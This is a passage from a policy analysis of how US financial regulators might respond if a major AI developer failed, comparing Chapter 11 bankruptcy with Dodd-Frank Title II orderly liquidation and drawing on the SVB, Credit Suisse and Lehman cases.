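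The episode suggests that the financial system could cope with Anthropic's shares becoming worthless. It is weaker evidence that the system could cope with a default, because no large AI developer stopped paying its bills that week. Lenders kept receiving interest, suppliers kept their customers and nobody called on Nvidia's guarantee. The Bank warned that in a more severe shock, investors could cover losses on shares by selling other assets, including government debt.

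Contagion could also be milder than investors fear if the failed developer's customers moved to its rivals. If OpenAI failed, Anthropic might gain revenue even as its own shares fell. Anthropic also has the proceeds of its listing and an adjusted operating profit, so it could wait some time before raising more money. Companies that rent out computing power are more exposed, because many have large debts to refinance and depend on a few customers.

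### A sectoral bust or an economy-wide crash

In a letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on January 22, 2026, Warren and three other Democratic senators, Richard Blumenthal, Chris Van Hollen and Tina Smith, argued that there was a systemic danger. They asked FSOC to formally investigate AI-related debt and to use the Office of Financial Research to obtain data from lenders. They wanted confirmation by February 13.

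The senators expected the trouble to start with companies like CoreWeave, which borrow to build data centers and have no other business to fall back on. In their scenario:

1. AI revenue grows too slowly, and one of these companies cannot repay its loans.
2. Private credit funds and other lenders take losses.
3. Investors conclude that they have overestimated revenue across the industry, and they mark down AI shares and debt.
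4. Those who lend for short periods to the exposed funds and firms withdraw their money.
5. The funds and firms sell assets cheaply and lend less, which hurts businesses and households outside the industry.

The price of insuring suppliers' debt in late 2025 suggested that investors considered some suppliers riskier than others. In the figures the senators cited, insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt cost about $151,000 a year in December, compared with $34,000 for Microsoft's. CoreWeave's debt cost around $640,000 to insure in November. The senators also pointed out that Nvidia owned part of CoreWeave, sold it chips and had promised to pay for computing capacity that CoreWeave could not sell. If demand fell, Nvidia could lose on all three.

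This chain is plausible, and its fourth step would turn an industry's losses into a financial crisis. The senators had the least evidence for that step because they did not identify which lenders to AI companies rely on funding that could be withdrawn overnight. An investigation could have identified those lenders. FSOC's AI working group already existed when the senators wrote, but its task included promoting AI in finance as well as watching for risks.

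Some of their revenue figures are now out of date. They cited an estimate that AI companies might bring in $60 billion in 2025 and noted that OpenAI expected $20 billion in annualized revenue. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of roughly $117 billion. The companies' computing commitments are so large that this growth does not settle the argument, but a forecast based on the 2025 figures would be too pessimistic.

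*After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali 2026), a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator report, distinguishes a sectoral bust from an economy-wide crash. In a sectoral bust, AI companies stop building, lay off workers and lose much of their share value, and some of their suppliers close. In an economy-wide crash, lenders also lose so much that they cut off credit to other industries, and some funds, insurers or financial firms may become insolvent.

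His model for a sectoral bust is the end of the dot-com boom. The Nasdaq fell 80 percent between March 2000 and October 2002, US shares lost $8.3 trillion, and Silicon Valley lost 200,000 jobs. In the 2008 crisis, by comparison, US household wealth fell by $17 trillion and nearly 9 million people lost their jobs.

Ramzanali thinks an AI bust could resemble 2008 because of the industry's scale and how it is financed. Seven technology companies made up 35 percent of the US stock market, and AI investment accounted for over 90 percent of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. A fall as steep as the dot-com crash could cost American households more than $20 trillion. The financing involves private credit, special-purpose companies and large technology firms that own parts of one another. Much of the money in private credit comes from pensions, life insurance and retirement accounts.

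The argument from scale supports a forecast of recession better than one of financial crisis. Ben Bernanke pointed out in a 2012 speech that the dot-com bust destroyed at least as much paper wealth as the fall in house prices, yet caused only a mild recession and no major financial instability. The fall in house prices did more damage because banks and other firms had financed mortgages with borrowed money that lenders could quickly withdraw. An official should therefore give more weight to Ramzanali's second reason, which the Fed's figures on borrowing have strengthened since he wrote in March.

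The senators and Ramzanali both describe a general collapse in AI investment. Their evidence supports watching the whole industry, and perhaps limiting how much banks and insurers lend to it. It gives less support to designating OpenAI, because the crash they describe could start at a data-center company while OpenAI was still solvent.

### Shareholders, lenders and the absence of depositors

One reason to doubt that a developer's failure would be systemic is that shareholders have supplied most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's money. Shareholders are paid last when a company fails, so they absorb losses before its creditors do. A pension fund that lost its stake in OpenAI would be poorer but would not have to stop paying pensions immediately, whereas a bank that lost the same amount on loans it financed with deposits could fail.

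Computing contracts weaken this argument because a supplier becomes a creditor when the developer breaks its contract. If Anthropic failed with most of its $441 billion of non-cancellable commitments unpaid, suppliers' claims could exceed its remaining assets. Suppliers with other income, such as Microsoft or Google, would suffer but survive, whereas a company that had borrowed to serve a single developer might fail.

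AI developers also have no depositors and few lenders who could withdraw their money overnight, so they are unlikely to run out of cash within days, as Lehman did. A slower run is still possible, in which customers avoid long contracts with a company they think is failing, suppliers ask for payment in advance, and new investors wait for a lower price. Each of these makes failure more likely, which gives others a reason to act early too. But the process would take months, giving banks time to test other models, lenders time to set money aside, and FSOC time to collect data.

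On balance, those who doubt that an AI developer's failure would threaten financial stability have the better case if the developer fails alone, but their case weakens if several heavily indebted data-center companies are failing too. FSOC would find it easier to show that those companies threaten their lenders than that the developer does, because the companies owe the lenders money directly.

### Would Chapter 11 contain the damage?

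Chapter 11, which leaves a company's managers in charge while a judge approves major decisions, fits an AI developer better than it fitted Lehman. As soon as the developer files, an automatic stay bars creditors from seizing its assets or collecting old debts. Its suppliers generally cannot cancel contracts just because it has filed. A cloud company owed money for October would have to keep the models running in November, as long as the developer paid for November.

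Lehman got less protection from bankruptcy's automatic stay than an AI developer would, because the Bankruptcy Code lets counterparties end most derivatives and short-term funding contracts immediately. Lehman had about 900,000 derivatives contracts. An AI developer would have few, and its main contracts are for computing, which the stay covers.

The developer could also ask the judge to let it abandon contracts it no longer wanted. This would pass much of its problem to suppliers, who would have claims for damages but might recover only a fraction of them. Landlords do especially badly because the bankruptcy code caps their claims for future rent. On a lease with 15 years left at $1 billion a year, the landlord could claim at most about $2.25 billion, plus any overdue rent. If the landlord had borrowed $8 billion to build the data center and could not find another tenant, its lenders would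 bear much of the loss.

Paying the bills during a Chapter 11 case would be harder. OpenAI's expected cash burn for 2026 averages $3.75 billion a month. A company in Chapter 11 can borrow by offering new lenders priority over most old debts. LyondellBasell, a chemicals company, borrowed about $8 billion this way in 2009, one of the largest such loans from private lenders. A loan that size would cover OpenAI's burn for about two months. General Motors needed about $33 billion the same year, and the US and Canadian governments provided it because private lenders would not.

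A bankrupt developer would need to borrow less than its earlier cash burn suggests, because it could stop training new models and cancel planned expansion. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had about $21 billion of operating costs, excluding stock compensation, and $10 billion of revenue. It would have to cut those costs by about half to operate without new loans. But customers pay for the latest models, so a developer that stopped training might begin losing customers within months.

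A quick sale is therefore more realistic than a long reorganization. The Bankruptcy Code gives a company 120 days in which only it can propose a plan, and a judge can extend that to 18 months. But the company can sell its business without waiting for a plan. The court approved the sale of Lehman's US brokerage to Barclays within a week of the bankruptcy filing, and General Motors completed its sale in 39 days.

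The difficulty is finding a buyer that can pay and that regulators will accept. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have the money and the data centers, but any of them buying the developer would raise competition concerns. In a bankruptcy sale, the initial waiting period for merger review is only 15 days, though the authorities can extend it by asking for more information. A group of investors would face fewer objections but might struggle to raise money if AI shares had just collapsed. The judge would also want to allow enough time for rival bids, since a rushed sale to the only bidder could leave creditors with less.

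A failing AI developer's staff may leave quickly. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened within days to leave for Microsoft. In a bankruptcy, employees' shares would probably be worthless and rivals would be hiring. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A judge can approve bonuses for researchers who stay, but the Bankruptcy Code makes it very hard to pay such bonuses to senior executives.

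The outcome would depend heavily on how early the developer filed. With three months of cash and an interested buyer, it could probably keep serving customers until a sale closed, and officials would struggle to show that Chapter 11 had failed to protect the financial system. If its managers waited for another funding round and filed with a week's cash left, the automatic stay would stop suppliers from cutting it off over old debts but would not require them to provide new computing without payment.

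## Deciding to place a company in orderly liquidation

When officials expect Chapter 11 to go badly for a failing financial company, Title II lets them put the FDIC in charge within days. They could not do this to an AI developer, because the Treasury Secretary must first find that the company is financial, and a court can review that finding. Officials have never used this power, and their choices during the bank runs of March 2023 suggest that they might also avoid using a similar power over AI developers.

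### The recommendation

Two boards and the Treasury Secretary must all agree before the FDIC can take over a company against its will. The law professor Jeffery Zhang calls this a process with "three keys" in *Too Scared to Use* (2026).

Under section 203, the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors and the FDIC's board each vote on whether to recommend a receivership, either on their own initiative or at the Treasury Secretary's request. Each board needs the votes of two-thirds of the members then serving, which means five of the Fed's seven governors and four of the FDIC's five directors when every seat is filled.

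For a broker or dealer, the Securities and Exchange Commission votes instead of the FDIC, and a two-thirds majority is also required. For an insurer, the director of the Federal Insurance Office, a Treasury unit, must approve instead. The same rules apply if the company's largest US subsidiary is a broker, dealer or insurer. An AI developer is none of these, so the FDIC would vote.

The boards must put their recommendation in writing and cover eight subjects:

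- whether the company is in default or in danger of it
- how its default would affect financial stability
- how its default would affect poor, minority and underserved communities
- what the FDIC should do
- how likely a private rescue is
- why bankruptcy is not appropriate
- what would happen to creditors, business partners and shareholders
- whether the company meets the definition of a financial company

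If a developer still had a few months of cash, the boards would struggle to explain why bankruptcy was not appropriate, and would find it even harder to show that the developer was a financial company.

### The Secretary's seven findings

The Secretary then consults the President and decides whether the company meets all seven conditions in section 203(b):

| The Secretary must find that | Applied to a failing AI developer | Can the court review it? |
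|---|---|---|
| The company is in default or in danger of default | True once it cannot pay its bills | Yes |
| Its failure, and its resolution under ordinary law, would have serious adverse effects on US financial stability | Hard to show if it fails alone | No |
| No viable private alternative would prevent the default | Depends on whether investors, a supplier or a rival will pay | No |
| The effects on creditors, business partners and shareholders are appropriate, given the effect on financial stability | Debatable, since suppliers could lose a great deal | No |
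| A receivership would avoid or reduce the harm, considering the cost to the Treasury and the risk of encouraging recklessness | Depends on whether the FDIC could keep the models running | No |
| A federal regulator has ordered the company to convert any convertible debt that is subject to such an order | Probably a formality | No |
| The company is a financial company | False | Yes |

The condition on convertible debt concerns bonds that a regulator can order a company to turn into shares, so that bondholders absorb losses. No federal regulator has that power over OpenAI or Anthropic. Taken literally, the act might therefore make the finding impossible, but Congress presumably meant only that any such conversion should come before a receivership.

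### Why a solvent developer is out of reach

The U.S. Congress defined "in default or in danger of default" in four alternative ways. A company meets the definition if any one of these is true:

- It has filed for bankruptcy or is likely to do so promptly.
- It has suffered, or is likely to suffer, losses that will use up all or nearly all of its capital, and it has no reasonable prospect of avoiding this.
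- Its assets are, or are likely to be, worth less than its obligations.
- It is, or is likely to be, unable to pay its undisputed bills in the normal course of business.

All four conditions are financial. If a developer released a model that helped criminals attack banks, the Secretary could not use Title II against it while it remained solvent and able to pay its bills, however much damage the model did.

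On any ordinary view, Anthropic's obligations do not exceed its assets. Its non-cancellable computing commitments are more than twice the cash and securities it may hold, but it will receive computing in return for those payments, and investors value the company at far more than the commitments.

OpenAI is a slightly harder case because the act does not say how soon a company's money must be "likely" to run out. A judge would probably expect evidence of a missed payment, a failed funding round or a similar sign that default is near. An aggressive Secretary might argue that OpenAI is in danger of default because its cash could run out within three years, but the same reasoning would apply to almost any start-up that loses money and needs new investors.

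### Consent or a sealed petition

After making the findings, the Secretary notifies the FDIC and the company. If the company's directors consent, the Secretary appoints the FDIC as receiver without going to court. Section 207 protects directors from liability to shareholders and creditors for consenting in good faith.

A developer's directors would still have good reasons to refuse. Title II requires the FDIC to remove the managers responsible for the company's condition, whereas Chapter 11 normally leaves managers in charge. Filing for Chapter 11 first would not prevent a receivership, because a bankruptcy filing counts as default and the FDIC's appointment would end the bankruptcy case.

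An official should not treat a developer's consent as a way around the definition of a financial company, because consent would not turn a software company into one. If the developer consented, no judge would review the FDIC's appointment as receiver beforehand, but the Secretary's finding that the developer was a financial company would still be plainly wrong. Suppliers who lost billions of dollars could later argue that the FDIC had never had authority over the company.

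If the directors refuse, the Secretary petitions the federal district court in Washington under seal. The procedure in section 202 runs as follows:

1. The court notifies the company and holds a confidential hearing, at which the company may oppose the petition.
2. The judge considers only whether the Secretary was "arbitrary and capricious" in finding that the company is in default or in danger of it, and that it is a financial company.
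3. If the judge upholds both findings, the judge must immediately authorize the Secretary to appoint the FDIC.
4. If the judge rejects either one, the judge must give written reasons, and the Secretary may amend the petition and file it again at once.
5. If the judge has not ruled within 24 hours of receiving the petition, it is granted "by operation of law" and the liquidation begins automatically.

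The company has 30 days to appeal, but no court can suspend the receivership in the meantime. The appeals court and the Supreme Court may consider only the same two findings.

Court review under Title II is much narrower than the review MetLife received. A company could not object that officials had failed to show damage to the economy, so the Secretary's estimate of the harm could be as weak as FSOC's and still stand. Lawyers for a failing company would have to concentrate on its accounts.

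### Why the petition would fail against an AI developer

An AI developer could defeat the petition with its accounts alone, which would show that its revenue falls far short of the 85 percent test. The "arbitrary and capricious" standard is lenient, but the Secretary would still need a rational basis for treating tens of billions of dollars in software sales as financial revenue. The Secretary would also have to follow the FDIC's rule on classifying revenue.

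Even in an emergency, the act makes no exception for a company whose failure would be especially harmful, and the judge may not consider that harm when deciding whether the company meets the definition of a financial company. The Secretary could file again after losing, but a new petition would have to rely on the same revenue.

If the judge missed the 24-hour deadline, the FDIC would take control of the developer even though it did not qualify. By the time an appeals court corrected the mistake, the FDIC might have sold the business, and many of the researchers might have left. A judge should be able to review an income statement within a day, so the deadline would matter more in a closer case, such as a company that leased chips and also repaired some of them.

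An earlier FSOC designation would get around the definition, but as of late 2026 FSOC had designated no AI developer.

### Objections to the secret 24-hour review

The Constitution bars the government from taking a person's property without "due process of law", which generally means notice and a fair chance to object. In testimony to Congress, Merrill (2013), a law professor at Columbia, argued that Title II makes the notice and hearing so short that they are "effectively meaningless". A company would have 24 hours to prove that it was not likely to default, and doing so could require detailed forecasts of its cash and the value of its assets.

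Shareholders and creditors would get no notice. Anyone who recklessly discloses the petition faces a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both. Creditors can later go to court over the amount the FDIC pays them, but shareholders have no comparable right. Merrill gave the example of a pension fund that believes a company could recover if it reorganized. The fund might learn about the case only after the FDIC had taken over, and could not then ask a court to reverse the decision.

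Merrill (2014), in *Dodd-Frank orderly liquidation authority*, raised two further constitutional objections. The ban on disclosure may violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The procedure may also violate Article III, which establishes the federal courts, because it uses a judge's authority to approve a decision the judge has little chance to examine. Kenneth Scott, another law professor, argued that Title II gives an official powers "far beyond banking law".

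The House Financial Services Committee's *Examining Constitutional Deficiencies and Legal Uncertainties in the Dodd-Frank Act* (2014) records several replies from the 2013 hearing at which Merrill testified. Timothy McTaggart, a former state bank regulator, argued that Congress may set deadlines for courts and decide how closely they review an agency. He added that courts had struck down fewer than 170 federal laws between 1789 and 2002. Representative Carolyn Maloney said that courts had already upheld the FDIC's power to seize banks, on which Congress modeled Title II.

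Merrill answered the comparison with banks by arguing that a bank can usually challenge a seizure on any legal or factual ground within 30 days afterwards. Title II instead holds the hearing before the seizure, when secrecy and speed matter most, and allows only a narrow appeal later. He wanted Congress to return to the original House bill, which put court review after the FDIC's appointment.

McTaggart also said the deadline was less severe than it looked, because the Washington court's rules require notice at least 48 hours before the Treasury files a petition. This notice would give a judge time to prepare but would not help shareholders who knew nothing about the case. *Dodd-Frank Resolution Authority* (2011), a post on the bankruptcy blog Credit Slips, called the court's rules "skeletal" and noted that half the text repeated the act.

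Merrill has the better argument about shareholders. The government has a good reason to keep a petition secret for a day, since news of it could start a run, but that reason disappears once the FDIC is in charge. Even under his solution, a court might be unable to restore a company after the FDIC has sold parts of it. He acknowledged that few banks challenge a seizure and that courts rarely undo one. Still, officials might prepare a case more carefully if they knew a judge would later examine all of it.

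Congress required some checks after the FDIC is appointed receiver. The Secretary must explain the decision to congressional leaders within 24 hours. The FDIC must publish a report on the company's finances and the FDIC's plans within 60 days, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, must review the Secretary's decision. These checks would not return anyone's property, though they could embarrass officials who acted badly.

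No court has decided whether Title II's procedure is constitutional. Eleven states joined a lawsuit against Title II, but the courts dismissed their claims because the government had not used the procedure against anyone. Merrill warned that the first company to face a petition would therefore raise these objections in the middle of a crisis, when officials would most need to act quickly.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the unused power

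The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 gave officials a chance to test their plans for failing financial companies. The bank had about $200 billion in assets and many technology companies as customers. On Wednesday, March 8, it announced that it needed to raise money to cover losses. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and on Friday California's regulator closed the bank and appointed the FDIC as receiver under ordinary bank law.

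In its 2022 resolution plan, Silicon Valley Bank said that the FDIC could sell it whole or in parts while minimizing disruption. But more than 90 percent of its deposits exceeded the deposit insurance limit, and customers of other banks were beginning to withdraw too. By Sunday evening, the authorities had promised to protect every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which had also failed. The Fed offered one-year loans to banks across the country. Silicon Valley Bank's failure cost the FDIC's insurance fund about $20 billion.

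The bank's parent company, SVB Financial Group, filed for Chapter 11 on March 17. A failed bank and its parent are normally handled separately. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts' *Sixth Report Pursuant to Section 202(e)* (2025) explains that the FDIC protects depositors and moves the bank's assets quickly, while the parent can reorganize in bankruptcy court.

To protect the uninsured depositors, officials used an exception in bank law that, like Title II, requires approval from two-thirds of the Fed's board, two-thirds of the FDIC's board and the Treasury Secretary, who must consult the President. They obtained these approvals over a weekend, so the number of people who must agree is probably not the main reason Title II remains unused.

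### Why officials avoid an untested procedure

Zhang gives two explanations. The first is that living wills and orderly liquidation deal with one company at a time, while a panic affects many. Closing one bank in an orderly way does not reassure depositors at other banks. He argues that confidence returned in 1933, 2008 and 2023 only after the government supported whole markets or the whole banking system.

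The second is that officials are afraid to try something new when a mistake could cause a financial crisis. At the start of a panic, they often cannot tell whether a problem is limited to one company or shared by many. Silicon Valley Bank had unusually many uninsured deposits, but rising interest rates had reduced the value of bonds at every bank. When officials face that uncertainty and pressure from wealthy people with money at stake, they tend to choose a rescue that has worked before.

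One of those people was David Sacks, who as a White House adviser in 2025 ruled out a federal bailout for AI. On March 10, 2023, he wrote, "Stop this crisis NOW," and called on the authorities to announce that all depositors would be safe. Protecting a bank's depositors is different from rescuing an AI company's shareholders, but the episode is a reason to doubt promises people make before a crisis.

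Zhang's other main example is Credit Suisse, a Swiss bank that collapsed the same month. A year earlier, Switzerland's financial regulator had called the bank's emergency plans "effective and ready to implement". An international review later found that the authorities could have carried out a resolution. They instead arranged for UBS, the country's other giant bank, to take over Credit Suisse, with about $108 billion in support from the central bank and a government guarantee against some losses. They thought a merger would provide more immediate certainty.

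Credit Suisse supports Zhang's argument better than Silicon Valley Bank does, because the Swiss authorities had a prepared alternative and declined to use it. Zhang calls Silicon Valley Bank an opportunity to use Title II, which excludes insured banks. The FDIC could have used it only on the parent company, but depositors were worried about the bank itself. The FDIC also did part of what resolution planners recommend by keeping the bank open under a temporary company until it found a buyer.

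To build confidence in the system, Zhang wants officials to practice on companies whose failure would be serious but manageable. The Fed took nine months to create six emergency lending programs during the 2008 crisis, but created thirteen in two months during the 2020 pandemic, when it had the earlier programs to copy. He suggests lowering the asset threshold for the resolution rules from $250 billion to perhaps $25 billion, which would cover at least 85 bank holding companies.

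That change would help with living wills but not with Title II, which has no minimum size. The main obstacle to practicing Title II on a medium-sized company is that the Treasury Secretary must find that the company's failure would seriously harm financial stability. Congress would have to relax that requirement too.

### What this implies for a copy written for AI

A law that copied Title II for only the largest AI developers would have the same weakness, and it would be worse. More than 3,500 US banks have failed since 1933, so the FDIC has had a lot of practice closing them, but no agency has ever run a failed AI developer. Because there are only a handful of leading developers, the law might first be used on a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue. If the law also covered smaller AI companies, the receiver could learn how to move model weights and keep customers connected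 in cases where a mistake would do less harm.

Officials dealing with a developer would also have different alternatives. A developer has no deposits to guarantee, and the Fed can no longer lend to rescue a single company. The familiar choice would be Chapter 11, perhaps with a government loan like the one General Motors received. That money came from a program Congress created during the 2008 crisis, so officials would probably need a new vote to make a similar loan. If Zhang is right, they would still be tempted to ask Congress for money before trying a new kind of receivership.

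Zhang's argument applies less strongly to a developer that fails alone, because officials would probably have months to prepare. It applies more strongly if investors lose confidence in several AI companies and their data-center suppliers at once. Taking over one developer would then do little to reassure the others' lenders, and officials would again look for an industry-wide measure.

### A weekend with a failing developer

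Suppose a developer earned $20 billion from its models last year and $200 million in interest. It has $1 billion left and owes its cloud suppliers $3 billion on Monday. On Thursday evening, its largest investor withdraws from a funding round. Officials who tried to use Title II would get no further than the Secretary's findings:

| Time | Step under Title II | Result for this developer |
|---|---|---|
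| Friday morning | The Treasury asks the Fed and the FDIC for a recommendation and gives the court 48 hours' notice | The developer cannot pay Monday's bill, so it is in danger of default |
| Friday afternoon | Staff at the Fed and the FDIC draft the recommendation | They calculate that about 1 percent of its revenue is financial and warn that it does not qualify |
| Saturday | The boards vote, and the Secretary consults the President and makes the findings | The process stops here, because the Secretary cannot find that the developer is a financial company |
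| Sunday morning | The directors consent or the Treasury files a petition | If the Secretary went ahead anyway, the developer could defeat the petition with its accounts |
| By Monday morning | The judge rules or the 24 hours run out, and the FDIC takes over | The FDIC has no authority to act |

Good lawyers would see the problem on Friday, so officials could spend the weekend preparing for Chapter 11 instead. They could help the developer look for a lender and urge its cloud suppliers to keep the models running for a few more days. Bank regulators could find out which banks used the models for essential work. The developer would file for bankruptcy on Sunday night, before it missed the payment.

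If FSOC had designated the developer earlier, the process could continue past Saturday. The Secretary would then have to decide whether the developer's bankruptcy would seriously harm financial stability, and no judge could review that decision.

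## Running and paying for the liquidation

Suppose FSOC designated an AI developer before it failed, and the Treasury Secretary has appointed the FDIC as its receiver. The FDIC could take control immediately and keep the models running through a temporary company. Paying for this would be much harder, because the Treasury lends to a receiver against assets that the receiver can sell, and a failing AI developer might have few such assets and large losses every month.

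The FDIC has never run a Title II receivership. The FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024) describes its plans for resolving one of the largest US banks. The agency thinks it could adapt many of these plans to other financial companies. Martin Gruenberg, then the FDIC's chairman, conceded that until the agency succeeds with such a bank, "there will be questions as to whether it can be done", according to ABA Banking Journal (2024).

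### Taking control

Once appointed, the FDIC takes over all the powers of the company's shareholders, directors and officers. It can run the business, collect debts, hire contractors and sell assets. Shareholders and creditors lose every claim on the company's assets except the right to be paid in the order set by Congress.

The FDIC can also transfer any asset or liability to another company without anyone's consent. This would be useful with an AI developer, whose agreements with data owners, cloud companies and business customers may forbid such transfers. In Chapter 11, a company generally needs the copyright or patent owner's permission to transfer a license.

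The board of directors ceases to exist, and the FDIC appoints a new board and chief executive from a roster of candidates it has already vetted. It expects to keep most other staff, but it must remove the managers responsible for the failure. At an AI developer, the person who signed the computing contracts that ruined the company may also be the person the researchers came to work for. The FDIC would have to remove that person even if doing so set off departures like those OpenAI's staff threatened in 2023.

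The FDIC can recover the previous two years' pay from current and former senior executives and directors who were substantially responsible for the failure, with no time limit if there was fraud. An AI developer pays its executives largely in shares, so there may be little to recover from those who did not sell them.

### Moving the business to a bridge company

The FDIC can charter a bridge company and move the useful parts of the failed firm into it. Most unsecured debts and the old shares stay in the receivership. The FDIC may not transfer more debt than assets, so the bridge company starts out solvent.

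This tool would work on an AI developer. The bridge company could take the models, staff, customer contracts and the computing contracts it needs, so customers could keep using the same service. It would leave behind unpaid bills, along with contracts for data centers that aren't needed yet.

New managers would run the bridge company from day to day, while the FDIC would approve its funding, major sales and senior appointments. The bridge company can last two years, and the FDIC can extend that one year at a time, up to five years in total. The receivership, which deals with the old debts, can last three years, with up to two one-year extensions, or longer if lawsuits are unfinished.

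Selling a giant bank to a single buyer or to the public might be impossible, so the FDIC plans to give creditors shares and bonds in a successor company instead of cash. It expects the exchange to take at least nine months, because the successor needs audited accounts and an independent valuation.

With an AI developer, the exchange could create a competition problem, because many of the largest creditors would be computing suppliers, some of which also compete with the developer. If Anthropic failed and SpaceX, which owns xAI, received shares for its unpaid computing bills, SpaceX would own part of a rival. The FDIC could try to give such suppliers bonds or cash instead, but it must generally treat creditors of the same rank alike.

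### Holding contracts together and ranking claims

When a bank fails, its trading partners want to end their derivatives and other financial contracts and sell the collateral. Title II stops them for one business day. If the FDIC moves the contracts to a bridge company or a solvent buyer in that time, the trading partners can't use the failure as grounds to end them.

An AI developer would have few such contracts, but section 210 also covers ordinary ones. For 90 days, nobody may end a contract with the failed company without the FDIC's consent. A cloud supplier therefore could not cancel over an unpaid earlier bill, though the FDIC would have to pay for any new computing. This power would work for an AI developer, but Chapter 11's automatic stay already has much the same effect.

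The FDIC can also repudiate, or cancel, burdensome contracts. The other party then has a claim for its direct losses but not for lost profits. If a cloud company lost $10 billion of its investment plus the profit it had expected, it could probably claim only the $10 billion. The claims on a failed developer could therefore be far smaller than its headline commitments. Smaller claims would leave more for other creditors, but they would not help a supplier that had borrowed against the expected income from the contract.

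Lenders with collateral have first call on that collateral. Everyone else must wait for the classes above them to receive full payment:

| Order | Claim | Example at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The receiver's expenses | Computing used after the takeover |
| 2 | Money owed to the US government | Taxes, or a loan from the Treasury |
| 3 | Employees' wages, up to a cap | A researcher's last salary payment |
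| 4 | Contributions to benefit plans, up to a cap | Unpaid retirement contributions |
| 5 | General creditors | Suppliers with old bills or canceled contracts |
| 6 | Creditors who agreed to rank lower | Holders of subordinated bonds, if any |
| 7 | Pay owed to senior executives and directors | The chief executive's last salary payment |
| 8 | Shareholders | Investors, and staff with shares |

The receiver's borrowing from the Treasury falls in one of the top two classes.

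Creditors have at least 90 days to file claims, and the FDIC normally has 180 days to decide on each one. A creditor who disagrees with the decision can sue. The FDIC can also pay an advance dividend, a first installment based on a cautious estimate of what the assets will bring in. This could be one of Title II's most useful features in an AI failure, because a company that had borrowed to build data centers for the developer could use the money to pay its own lenders, which might stop the losses from spreading. But the FDIC can only pay advance dividends if the developer has enough assets to support them.

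### Single point of entry

For the largest US banks, the FDIC plans to put only the parent company into receivership, a strategy it calls "single point of entry". The parent's main role is to own subsidiaries, which take deposits, trade and make loans. The subsidiaries stay open while the parent's shareholders and bondholders absorb the losses.

Take a simplified bank whose parent owns subsidiaries worth $60 billion. The parent paid for them with $20 billion from shareholders and $40 billion from long-term bonds. Then:

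1. The subsidiaries lose $30 billion, so they are now worth $30 billion, while the parent still owes $40 billion.
2. The FDIC becomes the parent's receiver and moves the subsidiaries to a bridge company. The bonds stay behind.
3. The bridge company owns $30 billion of subsidiaries and owes nothing to the old bondholders, so it has $30 billion of capital.
4. The bondholders eventually receive shares and bonds in the successor worth $30 billion, or 75 cents on the dollar. The old shareholders receive nothing.

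Depositors lose nothing because the parent's bonds absorb the losses first. Bondholders also cannot demand early repayment, so they can't start a run. This works only if the parent has enough long-term debt, which is why the Federal Reserve has required the largest banks to issue a minimum amount of it since 2017. The Fed also limits the parent's other borrowing so that few creditors would have to take losses at short notice.

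*The FDIC's resolution plan for failed megabanks is an empty promise*, by the law professor Wilmarth, argues that losses imposed on the parent's shareholders and bondholders will not provide enough resources. In the example, a loss of $70 billion would use up the full $60 billion, and the subsidiaries' own creditors would bear the remaining $10 billion. The FDIC acknowledges that it might then have to put some subsidiaries into separate proceedings.

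Single point of entry would not work on OpenAI or Anthropic as they are now financed. Shareholders supplied most of their money, and by the time either company failed, that money would be gone. Neither company has a comparable layer of long-term parent debt that a receiver could turn into new capital.

The computing contracts could be another obstacle if an operating subsidiary signed them, because a receivership of the parent alone would leave the subsidiary's debts unchanged. The FDIC would need to take over the subsidiary too. Section 210 allows this if the subsidiary is also failing and the FDIC and the Treasury Secretary agree that a takeover would help. The section's wording does not require the subsidiary to be a financial company, so once the parent qualified, the FDIC could take over a pure software company under it.

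### The FDIC's study of Lehman

The FDIC, which would carry out a Title II liquidation, produced the best-known estimate of what one could achieve. FDIC (2011) calculated that Lehman Brothers' general unsecured creditors could have recovered 97 cents on the dollar under Title II. Lehman's bankruptcy plan of January 2011 forecast 21.4 cents for its senior unsecured creditors.

The study imagines that Dodd-Frank was already in force in 2008:

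- **March.** After Bear Stearns nearly fails, FDIC staff work inside Lehman with other regulators and begin valuing its assets.
- **Spring.** Regulators tell Lehman's directors that there will be no rescue and give them until July to sell the company or raise capital.
- **August.** The FDIC invites bids. Buyers can take all of Lehman and share future losses on its worst assets with the receiver, or leave those assets behind.
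- **September.** Barclays wins and takes over Lehman's operations at the moment of failure.

Lehman's parent company had about $210 billion of assets, of which possible buyers considered $50 billion to $70 billion doubtful. The study assumes that these assets lose $40 billion. Shareholders and subordinated lenders absorb the first $35 billion of the loss. The remaining $5 billion falls on creditors who are owed $175 billion, so they lose about 3 cents on the dollar.

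The study's arithmetic is sound, but it relies on generous assumptions. Karen Petrou, who runs a financial consultancy, told American Banker that the study was "clearly designed to validate" the FDIC's approach. If the doubtful assets had lost the full $70 billion, creditors would have lost $35 billion and recovered 80 cents on the dollar. Based on the study's list of debts, recovery would have fallen to 21.4 cents only if Lehman had lost about $173 billion of its $210 billion in assets.

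Most of the gap between 97 and 21.4 cents therefore depends on two other assumptions, that a buyer takes over before panic destroys the value of the business and that nobody makes a claim on the guarantees Lehman's parent had given for its affiliates. Such claims could have added greatly to the parent's debts. The FDIC also assumes that an offer to share losses would have helped win over the British regulators who blocked Barclays. The 21.4 cents was itself a forecast.

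The study is more convincing about the value of early preparation. More than two years after Lehman filed for bankruptcy, its ordinary creditors had received nothing, while advisers' fees had passed $1 billion. The FDIC's preparations can also push managers to find a buyer. Of the 150 banks it prepared to close between 1995 and 2007, only 56 failed. But from 2008 to 2010, 322 of the 432 banks it prepared to close failed, which suggests that private buyers become scarce in a crisis.

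An AI developer's slower decline could give the FDIC the months of preparation that the Lehman study assumes. The FDIC would still need a buyer, and an industry-wide slump could discourage most candidates.

Bankruptcy could also be improved. In *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers*, Fleming and Sarkar describe a proposal by some economists for a modified Chapter 11, called Chapter 14, for financial companies with more than $100 billion in assets.

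### Borrowing from the Orderly Liquidation Fund

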